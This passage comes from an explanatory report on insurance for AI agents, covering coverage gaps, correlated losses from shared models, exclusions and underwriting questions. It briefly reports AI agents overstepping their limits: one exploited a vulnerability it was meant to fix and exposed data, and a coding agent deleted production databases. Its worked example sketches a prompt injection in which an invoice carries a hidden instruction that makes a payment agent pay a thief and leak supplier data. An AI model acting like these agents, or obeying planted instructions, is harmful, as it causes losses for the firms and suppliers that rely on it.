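| No position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7% as an upper bound, because insurers pay according to the contract, which may contain limits and exclusions that a product page leaves out. They expect that coding the actual policies would produce a substantially smaller figure. The 52.7% therefore doesn't mean that insurers would pay about half of AI claims.

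The choice of products also raises the figure. More than half of the 26 advertise AI cover, a market that CSIS describes as still "boutique", and the study weights each one the same as an ordinary cyber insurance product. Some of the 55 threats, such as direct and indirect prompt injection, also overlap heavily.

The cover insurers advertise also bears little relation to the incidents that occur. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although insurers advertised cover for it in seven products. Insurers advertised cover for deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, in only three.

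The study sorts threats into four tiers: those that insurers cover, those that policies don't mention, those that insurers exclude, and those outside conventional insurance. The last tier contains three problems, one of which is "AI-washing", in which a company misleads investors about its AI. Liability insurance has never covered deliberate misrepresentation.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes an AI agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. None of the 26 insurance products expressly covered or excluded this risk. Leung and colleagues argue that it depends on both luck and how a company sets up its agent. The company should therefore remove one of the three capabilities before seeking insurance, and insurers should check the set-up before offering cover.

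That is the right order, but a policy could still pay for the remaining losses, as Leung and colleagues agree. The payment agent's approval step and cap make its remaining risk much easier to insure.

### When one weakness affects every policyholder

The third problem, and the only one Leung and colleagues consider new, is that many companies depend on the same few models. This undermines the earlier calculation for 1,000 firms, which assumed that thefts were independent.

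Suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and that one year in ten, attackers discover a weakness that raises their success rate from 2% to 20%. Each firm then suffers ten thefts on average instead of one, and the insurer owes

1,000 × 10 × $4,000 = $40 million.

| | Independent thefts | With a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $4 million | $7.6 million |
| Standard deviation | $126,000 | $10.8 million |
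| Loss in a bad year | About $4.3 million | $40 million |

An insurer whose premiums equaled the average annual loss of $7.6 million would still be $32.4 million short if the first year were bad. Adding customers wouldn't help, because a bad year would cost ten times as much as an ordinary one however many firms were insured. The insurer could also set its premiums too low if it relied on past claims. There is a 59% chance that five years would pass without a bad one, and it would then estimate an expected loss of only $4,000 per firm.

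The insurer could limit its losses by requiring firms to switch off an agent's payments after the third theft in a year. Nearly every firm would reach three thefts in a bad year, so losses would total about $12 million instead of $40 million. Spreading customers across several vendors would help less than it seems, because some attacks, including those in Gray Swan's benchmark, work on more than one model.

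Shared dependence also existed before AI. Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber losses reported between 1971 and 2009 and found that 16.8% were related to a loss at another firm. CSIS argues that the architecture of each organization's own systems limits how far cyber losses spread, but that nothing similar limits a defect in an AI model. Yet CSIS also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when conventional software failed at many companies at once, so the difference is probably one of degree. A single model may do hiring, lending and legal research for thousands of firms, so its failure could lead to claims under many kinds of insurance policy.

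CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, has tried to classify these events. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describe six "event families":

1. Media, regulatory and protected information: the design of the AI creates legal exposure, as in a copyright dispute over training data.
2. Output generation failure: the AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it.
3. Automated decision failure: the AI itself makes a bad decision.
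4. AI physical perils: a bad decision injures someone or damages property.
5. Adversarial exploitation: attackers use AI, or trick it, as in prompt injection.
6. Supply chain and dependency failure: a shared model or another part of the AI supply chain fails or becomes unavailable.

The payment agent's losses could fall into several families. A loss from paying the wrong supplier without any attack belongs in the third, and a loss from a fraudulent email that hijacks the agent belongs in the fifth. If thieves use one newly found weakness to hijack 1,000 agents, the event fits both the fifth and the sixth. An insurer that totals each family separately could count that event twice or underestimate it.

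One event in the sixth family has already happened. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release, under pressure from the US government, and it returned on 1 July. Customers lost access at the same time, although losing a model for a few weeks is very different from losing money to theft.

Insurers also find it hard to measure their exposure. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what the company uses it for. One customer may use it to summarise meetings while another lets it make payments, and only the second adds much to the insurer's possible losses from theft.

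### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and state backstops

Leung and colleagues examined 26 products and found none that covers the combined losses of many insurers when a shared model fails. They compare several ways to fill this gap and expect companies to start with measures they can arrange themselves, such as using a second vendor. They expect governments to step in last, if at all.

| Remedy | How it works | Main objection |
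|---|---|---|
| Mutual | Firms pool their own losses and buy outside cover for the largest | Members may all depend on the same model |
| Reinsurance pool | Insurers share the largest losses | It is hard to define which customers belong in it |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors lose money if a specified event occurs | The event may not match the actual losses |
| State backstop | The government pays above a threshold | It can encourage carelessness |

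If the 1,000 firms formed a mutual and each paid the average of $7,600 a year, a bad first year would leave every member owing another $32,400. A mutual gives its members a reason to check each other's controls, but it doesn't make their losses independent. It would work better if its members used different models, or if it bought outside cover for the bad years.

The mutual could raise the missing $32.4 million by selling a catastrophe bond. Investors would earn interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified event occurred. For hurricanes, the event can be a measured wind speed. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. A bond triggered by a vendor withdrawing a model would have paid out in June 2026, when there might have been no thefts. It would also pay nothing if thieves quietly exploited a model that stayed online.

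Governments have supported insurance markets before. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did so for nuclear accidents, and after terrorist attacks the UK set up Pool Re in 1993 and the US passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. CSIS recommends preparing a layered scheme like Price-Anderson, in which insurers pay first, then an industry fund, and finally the government. It cites figures of about $500 million for the insurers' layer and the low tens of billions for the fund, from a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, and co-authors from insurers and AI developers.

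Losses from the payment agents would be far too small to reach the government's layer. At $40,000 per firm in a bad year, 12,500 firms would have to lose that much to use up even the first $500 million. A backstop is meant for much larger failures, such as a defect that causes medical injuries at thousands of hospitals.

Even for those, a scheme would need a clear definition of the event that triggers payment. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, whose insurers disputed roughly $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, citing an exclusion for acts of war. The dispute was not settled until January 2024. The nuclear model is also hard to copy because the US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.

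The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special help. In May 2026 they argued that worries about its insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

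That reply leaves out moral hazard. An insurer that expects the government to cover the worst year has less reason to limit how many of its customers depend on one model, so the guarantee could increase the risk before anyone makes a claim. The July report itself warns that the US terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. The layered design reduces the problem because insurers lose their own money first, but the government would still have to charge for its share.

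## Policies that cover, exclude or ignore AI losses

Like most companies, the payment company already has insurance. Insurers wrote much of the policy wording before language models had access to bank accounts, so whether they would pay for losses caused by a hijacked agent depends on how each policy treats AI.

An insurance policy can expressly cover an AI loss (affirmative cover), remove it from cover (an exclusion) or do neither (silent cover, under which the insurer may still have to pay). An insurer can widen or narrow a policy's cover by adding a clause called an endorsement.

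A policy that doesn't mention AI can cover a loss caused by AI only if it already covers that kind of loss. If an AI system overheats an oven and the factory burns down, the property insurer will probably pay, because the policy covers fire regardless of what controlled the oven. If an AI payment agent sends money to a thief, the same insurer will refuse, because the policy doesn't cover stolen bank balances. In US courts, the policyholder generally has to show that the loss falls within the policy's basic coverage, and the insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies.

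The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives examples of AI losses that existing policies may cover. Cyber or property insurance might cover lost business when a logistics platform fails, and directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance might cover a lawsuit by investors after a company overstates what its AI can do.

Affirmative cover is clearer, but it can be narrower. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, another law firm's guide, warns that an endorsement may limit protection to the scenarios it lists. An insurer can then argue that an unlisted AI loss is not covered, even though the old silent policy might have paid for it.

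### Where insurers stand

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organization, mapped these positions in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, they used policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators, databases of AI incidents, records of federal lawsuits, and state laws. They sorted insurers into three groups:

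- Some exclude AI losses. Romanosky and Robinson identified these directly from the filings.
- Some cover them, including Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and a few specialists.
- The largest group has taken no position. Romanosky and Robinson inferred its membership by elimination.

One insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy. RAND concludes that the silent group's policyholders may still have cover but are more likely to end up in a dispute over it.

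A weakness of the inference by elimination is that the filings come from the "admitted" market, where insurers hold a state licence and submit their wording to the regulator. Insurers in the surplus lines market, which covers unusual risks, mostly don't have to submit theirs. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported that some surplus lines insurers had already adopted AI exclusions. An insurer with no AI wording in the filings may therefore address AI in policies it didn't have to file.

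Romanosky and Robinson also compared lawsuits with incidents. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI in one database, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Of 713 public incidents in another, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. A likely reason for the difference is that authors can easily identify a wealthy developer that copied their books, while the victim of a deepfake often can't find out who made it.

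The lawsuit figure depends on what one counts. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that patent and copyright claims together made up about 23% of AI-related cases. RAND's incident figure also calls for caution, because the incidents in the databases are not fully confirmed.

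Neither figure is very informative about the payment company. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that deploy AI barely appear in the data yet. If a thief takes $4,000 through an agent and the company absorbs the loss, there will probably be no lawsuit or news story. An insurer therefore can't use either database to estimate how often this happens.

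RAND also describes how a "legal shock" could cause correlated losses without an attack or outage. In this scenario, a court ruling or enforcement action exposes many companies at once to claims over a practice they all adopted. An insurer with silent policies could then face claims for years of conduct that it had never priced.

### How far the exclusions go

The most widely available exclusions come from Verisk, a data company that owns the Insurance Services Office. Its three optional endorsements for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property (Coverage A), or commits a "personal and advertising injury" such as libel (Coverage B). PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the full text:

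- CG 40 47 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI under both coverages.
- CG 40 48 does so only under Coverage B.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form for products and completed work.

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for D&O, errors-and-omissions (E&O) and fiduciary liability policies. E&O insurance covers claims that a business did its work badly, and fiduciary cover protects people who manage employee benefits. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the exclusion applies to claims connected with any person's use of AI and claims over what the policyholder has said about AI.

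Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote another exclusion that is limited to the policyholder's own use of generative AI but applies to claims "in any way involving" that use.

| | Verisk, CG 40 47 | Berkley | Wording quoted by Dubose and Van Houten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Systems trained on data that can create content or responses | Any machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs, including predictions and decisions | Generative AI |
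| Whose AI | No limit stated | Any person's or entity's | The policyholder's |
| Link to the loss | "Arising out of" | "Based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | "In any way involving" |
| What it removes | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Any claim with that link | Any claim, damages or defence costs with that link |

Berkley's exclusion applies to anyone's AI, so it could bar coverage for a claim even when the insured company used no AI. For example, a criminal might use a chatbot to write a letter that fools one of the company's clerks, and a client might sue over the lost money. The exclusion expressly mentions a failure to detect content that a third party made with AI. It also mentions promises made by a chatbot, as in the Air Canada case.

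The exclusion also applies whether or not Ana Ruiz writes her memo, because it lists inadequate AI policies, the failure to write any, and statements that assess her company's AI risks. If an investor sued over the payment agent on any of these grounds, an insurer using this wording could refuse to pay. But even an "absolute" exclusion applies only to the policy that contains it, so Berkley's wording in a D&O policy doesn't affect the company's crime or cyber insurance.

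### What "arising out of" does

Many US courts read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal connection, which can fall well short of being the main cause. Suppose a shop assistant asks a chatbot to draft an instruction leaflet for a ladder, the chatbot gets an instruction wrong, and a customer falls. The injury arises out of generative AI on almost any reading, even though the shop could have checked the leaflet before printing it.

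If the chatbot's draft was correct and the assistant introduced the mistake while shortening it, the shop has a good argument that CG 40 47 doesn't apply. Under an exclusion worded "in any way involving", the shop would probably lose, because it used generative AI to produce the leaflet.

Courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and to resolve real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote them, so results will vary by state. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects a new generation of disputes over which losses the exclusions apply to. Insurance Journal reported that, as of July 2026, no leading case showed how courts would read them.

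If an insurer could have attached the CG 40 47 exclusion to a policy and chose not to, the policyholder can reasonably argue that the policy still covers some AI injuries. PropertyCasualty360 says that attaching such an endorsement generally reduces cover, which implies that a policy without one covers some of these injuries. But it also says that the standard liability forms never contemplated generative AI and that the endorsements merely clarify this.

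### Whether an agent's action counts as generative AI

Verisk's definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was doing when the harm occurred. The payment agent runs on a language model, which can create text, and its payment orders are text that the model generates and other software carries out. An injury caused by an agent's action therefore probably counts as arising out of generative AI.

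The wording favours the insurer because the definition includes "responses" and requires only the ability to create them. A policyholder could still object that making a payment looks more like a decision than a piece of content, citing Independent Agent's distinction between generative AI, which creates content, and regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions.

The definition is harder to apply to an example from Lyons, in which a miscalibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire defective run. Such a system typically sorts images rather than creating them. An insurer would have to argue that "pass" is a response, but then almost every trained model would count as generative, and the word would barely narrow the definition. Berkley avoids this problem by including decisions and predictions.

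National Law Review objects that the people who buy, sell and judge insurance can't understand Berkley's definition of AI because none of them are AI engineers. That seems overstated for the payment agent, which is AI under any definition. The objection is stronger for a spam filter or a sales-forecasting spreadsheet, which few managers would think to mention to their insurer.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

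No one seems to have published a count of the insurers that have adopted the Insurance Services Office's AI exclusions, and RAND had no data on this. The office's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, so an exclusion could spread widely, but that figure doesn't measure the share of companies that have lost cover.

Before the forms took effect, the co-founder of Testudo predicted in Independent Agent that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo is a start-up that sells liability cover for generative AI, so it had a commercial interest in that prediction.

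Later evidence on adoption is less definite. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing with regulators to use the exclusion forms, and she expected rapid adoption. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, which it may then attach to all its policies or to none. McMullin also said that insurers could lose customers by excluding something as common as AI, and that some may charge extra to cover AI risks instead.

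In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's argument that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks. CSIS goes further, describing the industry as "regulating by withdrawal", though this fits some kinds of insurance better than others. Fenwick finds the broadest exclusions in management policies such as directors and officers (D&O) insurance, and calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that sweeping exclusions are also starting to appear in crime policies, which matters more to a company worried about theft.

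Brokers have also resisted AI exclusions. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Ruiz can find out how her own company's policies treat AI losses only by reading them at each renewal. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover by revising definitions, so searching the policies for "artificial intelligence" isn't enough. For example, an insurer that redefined "computer system" to exclude autonomous software could end cover for the payment agent's losses without mentioning AI.

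### What triggers affirmative cover

Insurance products that sound alike can pay for quite different events. The last column of the table gives a likely answer based on public descriptions, but the contract could change it.

| Insurer | What the cover responds to | A thief hijacks the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Underperformance, hallucination, bias, and privacy, copyright or content problems | Depends on whether a hijack counts as underperformance |
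| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringing training data, EU AI Act violations | Probably not covered |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes | The closest match |
| Armilla | AI failures such as underperformance and hallucination | Depends on the policy |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Depends on the policy |
| Testudo | Other people's claims over AI errors, injuries or leaked data | Suppliers' losses, but not the company's own |

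AXA XL introduced its endorsement in late 2024 for firms that build their own AI applications. The payment company rents its model and doesn't train it, so this cover would be of little use to it. Hinton points out that Coalition's March 2024 endorsement is narrower than general cover for faulty AI output. Theft through a fraudulent instruction is close to what it describes, but the company would still need to check whether an instruction to an AI agent counts.

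A performance trigger fits frequent errors better than rare, expensive ones. Suppose an insurer pays only if fewer than 99.5% of an AI agent's payments are correct. If the agent makes 10,000 payments in a year and one sends $40,000 to a thief, its accuracy is 99.99% and the insurer owes nothing. If the agent instead misreads the amount on 100 small invoices, its accuracy falls to 99% and the insurer pays, even though suppliers may return most of the money.

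Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) both certifies and insures AI agents, and that the insurer CFC is adding wording that explicitly covers AI to existing technology, professional and cyber policies. A small company would probably find CFC's approach more convenient than buying a separate AI policy, which might leave two insurers arguing over which should pay.

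*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) cites cyber insurance as the precedent for affirmative AI cover. About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies that had never been priced to cover them. They first excluded those losses, then sold separate cyber policies. Lyons thinks AI is following the same pattern faster. Companies whose insurers exclude AI losses before affordable replacement policies are available will have a gap in coverage until then.

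### Why agents strain cyber policies

Most cyber policies cover losses from a specific security event, such as a server break-in or an employee's unauthorized access to company data. An AI agent can cause the same damage using access that the company deliberately gave it. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story published by Claims Journal, describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent instead exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The incident involves no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorized access at the start.

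*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted production databases at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. If an agent does this with access it already has, a policy that requires an intruder won't cover the loss. Some cyber policies also cover "system failure", an outage without an attack, and a company that relies on agents has good reason to ask for this coverage.

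Reuters found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI and adding few exclusions. QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new AI risks emerge, and that companies want AI included in broad cyber policies. Ryan Kratz, who runs MSIG USA's North American cyber business, said insurers would need to keep reviewing their policy language.

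These statements are reassuring about attacks in which criminals use AI to break in. Coverage for the payment agent remains unclear because QBE requires a conventional incident, and hijacking the agent through an ordinary email may not count as one.

Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions. According to Jenny Soubra of Verisk, one possible exclusion concerns systemic events, in which a single model contributes to losses at many organizations. It would remove cover in the years when a shared weakness causes the largest losses. Soubra also said some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event.

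That phrase could cause trouble because a language model that follows instructions in an email is, in one sense, doing what its developers trained it to do, although nobody wanted this result. The payment company should ask for wording that makes cover depend on whether it authorised the payment, which is much easier to prove than whether the model worked as designed.

In September AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses that would involve different policies: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. But Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the companies didn't say in their report which policy would pay for each loss.

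### One wrongful payment under four policies

Suppose a thief emails the payment company an invoice containing a hidden instruction. The agent prepares a $40,000 payment to the thief's account, a reviewer approves it without looking closely, and the bank sends the money. The hijacked agent also emails the thief copies of supplier invoices, which he uses to steal another $10,000 from the suppliers. Assume the company has all four policies below, with typical wording and no affirmative AI cover.

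| Policy | The company's $40,000 | The suppliers' $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Possible if the policy includes funds-transfer fraud | Possible if the leak counts as a security or privacy event |
| Crime | The best chance of payment | Unlikely, because the suppliers lost their own money |
| Technology E&O | Unlikely, because the company provided no technology service | Unlikely, for the same reason |
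| General liability | No, because theft is neither injury nor property damage | Unlikely, because the loss is purely financial |

Under the cyber policy, the company would argue that the thief used its systems without permission by controlling the agent. The insurer could reply that anyone may email the inbox and that the agent used its own login. It could also deny that a sentence in plain English is "malicious code". Even if the company wins these arguments, basic cyber cover may pay for the investigation but not the stolen money, which often requires cover under a separate funds-transfer section.

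A crime policy may cover computer fraud and social engineering. Computer fraud cover typically applies when someone uses a computer to cause a fraudulent transfer. Social engineering cover typically applies when an employee sends money because of a false instruction, and policies usually define an employee as a natural person.

US courts have disagreed about whether computer fraud insurance covers losses when an email deceives a person. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled for Medidata, a software company whose staff had wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails with a forged sender. In 2016 another appeals court ruled against the oil company Apache, because the fraudulent email was only incidental to a transfer that its staff had checked and authorised.

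A hijacked agent acting alone could be a stronger case for computer fraud cover than either of these, since the email causes a computer to send the money. But it is a weaker case for social engineering cover, because nobody deceived an employee. In this example a reviewer approved the payment, which helps with social engineering cover but lets the insurer cite Apache against a computer fraud claim. Computer fraud cover may be the only option for a payment below the company's $4,000 approval threshold, and the loss might not exceed the deductible, the part the company pays itself.

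The general liability insurer would refuse to reimburse the theft with or without CG 40 47. The endorsement could matter if a supplier's employee sued because the leaked invoices exposed a home address. A court might treat that as a personal injury under Coverage B, although many liability policies already exclude data leaks. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would give the insurer another reason to refuse the claim.

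Technology E&O insurance would help if the company ran the agent as a service for clients and lost a client's $40,000. The client could claim that the service was faulty, which such a policy covers unless it has an AI exclusion. A California law prevents defendants that used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the company couldn't escape the claim by blaming its agent.

The wording of a lawsuit, which the company doesn't control, can also change which policy applies. Fenwick calls this "classification risk". A supplier could describe the leaked invoices as a privacy breach, which suggests the cyber policy, while an investor could describe the same leak as poor oversight by directors, which suggests the D&O policy.

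All four policies would probably not pay if there were no thief. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and pays $4,000 to the wrong supplier. Nobody has committed a crime or broken into anything, and the company has harmed only itself. A separate AI policy that covers model errors might pay, but the company's best hope is to ask the supplier to return the money.

Large companies can fill such gaps through a captive, an insurance company that they own. Fenwick suggests using one to pay for losses that commercial insurers refuse to cover because of an AI exclusion. A captive pays with its owner's money unless it buys cover from another insurer, so it is mainly a way for the company to manage a risk it has accepted.

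The payment company is too small for that and should start with its crime policy. It could ask for an endorsement stating that a "fraudulent instruction" includes one given to an AI agent acting for the company, whether or not an employee also approved the payment. If the insurer refuses, Ruiz should record in her memo that the company has no confirmed insurance for the theft.

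## What underwriters ask about AI agents

Before an insurer agrees to cover a hijacked agent, Ana Ruiz will have to fill in an application form. Underwriting, the process in which an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price, usually starts with this form.

### What an application form does

Underwriters use the answers to sort applicants. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a paper from the Geneva Association and RAND, gives two examples from the insurer Allianz. Allianz declined to cover a financial company with inadequate protection on its devices and network. It also refused an airport that, among other weaknesses, didn't require multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code sent to a phone) for remote access.

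Depending on the answers, an underwriter may also offer cover only after the applicant adopts a control, or may make the control a condition of the policy.

Finally, the insurer relies on the applicant's answers. In At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), a senior officer declares that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry". If an answer is false or leaves something out, the insurer may rescind the policy, cancelling it as though it had never existed. The application and any document the applicant sends with it become part of the policy.

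A question helps an insurer sort applicants only if low-risk and high-risk applicants answer it differently. Suppose an insurer asks whether a person approves large payments. The payment company can say yes whether its reviewers catch every large fraud or miss 86.4% of them, the rate at which testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In the earlier illustration, hijacks cost the company $4,000 a year in the first case and $35,100 in the second.

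### The questions on real forms

Published forms contain few questions about AI. Philadelphia Insurance Companies' *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Application* (2025) asks what share of revenue comes from AI software and services. It also asks applicants who produce original content whether they use generative AI to do so. Admiral Insurance's *Admiral Technology Professional Liability Application and General Liability Application* (February 2025) has a similar revenue question and asks whether companies with chatbots request users' consent.

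These questions mostly identify companies that sell AI or publish what it produces, and the payment company does neither. If it applied to Philadelphia, it could truthfully report no AI revenue and no AI-generated content, and the underwriter would not learn that a language model reads strangers' emails and schedules payments.

The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* is more detailed but is for companies that make AI software. It asks whether they build their own models or rely on someone else's, which outside tools and data they depend on, and whether customers can deploy agents in their systems.

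At-Bay asks nothing about AI in the 31 questions on its cyber form or the 38 in its *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026). Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* reports that At-Bay also deliberately put nothing specific to AI in its policies. At-Bay's Adam Tyra told Hurley that coverage depends on the fact of a loss. This helps a policyholder with a claim, because nobody has to argue over whether AI caused the loss, but an underwriter still needs to know what makes a loss likely.

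Some ordinary fraud questions do apply to the payment agent. At-Bay asks whether at least two employees authorize and verify every transfer over $25,000. At the payment company, the agent prepares each payment and one reviewer approves it. Ruiz would have to answer no, because the agent isn't an employee and doesn't count as the second check. She could answer yes if she added a second reviewer for transfers over $25,000, although a thief who knew the threshold could ask for slightly less.

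Philadelphia Insurance Companies and Admiral Insurance both ask how the applicant verifies a change of bank details. This may be the most useful question on either form for the payment company, because a fraudulent email announcing a new account can fool both an AI agent and a clerk.

### What insurers and their advisers want to know

Guidance and commentary deal with agents more directly. CyberCube, the risk-modelling company, named three areas that insurers are watching, as reported by Snape, in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*:

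- Permissions: whether agents have only the access they need, a rule called least privilege.
- Controls: whether safeguards apply before an agent takes a high-impact action, such as deleting data.
- Monitoring: whether the company can see what its agents do and respond to abnormal behaviour.

Underwriters are beginning to send questionnaires about acceptable use, staff training and "human-in-the-loop" protocols, under which a person checks what the AI does, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan's summary of a Lloyd's Market Association report. Michael Phillips, head of cyber underwriting at the insurer Coalition, gave Hurley a list of ten controls that includes human oversight, model monitoring and vendor risk management. He offered the list as advice on reducing risk, so Coalition may not ask applicants about these controls.

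| Group | On a published form | In guidance or commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Share of revenue from AI (Philadelphia Insurance Companies, Admiral Insurance) | Which AI tools the company uses |
| Permissions | Whether access follows least privilege (Philadelphia Insurance Companies) | Whether agents have more access than they need |
| Controls before high-impact actions | Two employees for transfers over $25,000 (At-Bay) | Safeguards before an agent deletes data or changes systems |
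| Monitoring | Who monitors the network, and how (Admiral Insurance) | Whether the company can detect abnormal agent behaviour |
| Vendors | Critical suppliers with no substitute (Philadelphia Insurance Companies) | How the company manages risk from AI vendors |
| Human oversight | Nothing specific to AI | Who checks the AI's decisions |

Even a direct question about AI can be hard to answer. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* points out that Philadelphia's form doesn't meaningfully define AI, and that insurers may not specify whether a supplier's AI counts. It advises companies to agree on a written definition with the insurer, date their answers and state what they couldn't find out from suppliers.

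### How common AI questions have become

Accounts of the market disagree. *What Your Cyber Insurer Now Asks About AI*, an online guide, reports that W. R. Berkley, AIG, Great American, Hiscox and AXA XL added AI sections to their 2026 renewal applications. It says the most common topics are AI tools in use, acceptable use, data exposure, human oversight and incident response. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026), on the same website, says "Self-attestation is dead" because insurers now demand evidence such as logs and screenshots. *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes August renewal calls with new questions about how much autonomy a client's AI has and who watches it.

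By contrast, Selorm Kofi Domeh, a broking manager at the UK firm Talbot Jones, said that same month that insurers had no consistent set of questions about how clients use AI, according to Sellers in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*. Brokers largely had to volunteer whatever they judged important.

The published forms and the brokers are better evidence than the online guides. Brokers fill in applications for a living, while the first guide summarizes application updates, brokers' advice and insurers' public comments. Sneider's claim is also too strong, since At-Bay's June forms still rely on a signed declaration. But At-Bay is only one insurer, and Domeh was describing the UK. Five large insurers could each have added its own AI section without the market having a consistent set of questions. A company buying insurance in late 2026 can therefore expect detailed AI questions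 from some insurers and none from others.

A UK company has to tell its insurer about its AI agent even if the insurer doesn't ask. The Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask more. An agent's ability to send money to strangers is surely material. In the US, applicants generally have less of a duty to volunteer information, though the rules vary by state.

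### Whether the answers predict losses

Research on ordinary cyber insurance gives some idea of how well questionnaires work. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues analysed cyber policies and their application forms. The forms covered technology, organization, internal policies and legal compliance, but had gaps on supplier security. Pain and Romanosky cite the 2019 study as evidence that questionnaires often understate technical features that matter. The study examined what insurers asked, but didn't test whether the answers predicted claims.

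A 2025 study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, which Pain and Romanosky summarise, came closer. Ning used a large broker's records of US cyber policies sold between 2019 and 2022, and surveys in which companies assessed their own security. The self-assessments predicted which companies obtained cover, but security scores that outside firms calculated by scanning companies' systems did not, even though such scores have helped predict incidents. Insurers therefore seem to have relied on what applicants told them when a more predictive measure may have been available.

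Some caution is needed because smaller insurers may not have had access to the scores, and the firms that produce them sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes them less useful for predicting the next one. Ning also found no sign in these data that companies became riskier after buying insurance, as they might if cover made them careless.

Insurers and brokers have also studied their own claims. The broker Marsh found that organizations that regularly tested their incident response plans were significantly less likely to have breach-related claims. Allianz found that policyholders' decisions had significantly influenced the size of the loss in more than 80% of large claims. Neither finding shows how much a control helps by itself, because organizations that test their plans are probably better run in other ways, and Allianz looked only at companies that had already suffered a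 large loss.

If companies that rehearse make fewer claims, an underwriter can use rehearsal to sort applicants without knowing whether it prevents claims or is just something careful companies do. But the correlation may weaken once companies start rehearsing only because the form includes a question about it.

No published study seems to have compared answers about AI agents with later claims.

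### The claim that standard controls fail in 92% of AI incidents

In November 2026, Hinton reported Erin Kenneally's finding that no standard cyber control would have helped in about 92% of AI incidents. If that were true of AI losses in general, most security questions on existing forms would be useless for judging AI risk.

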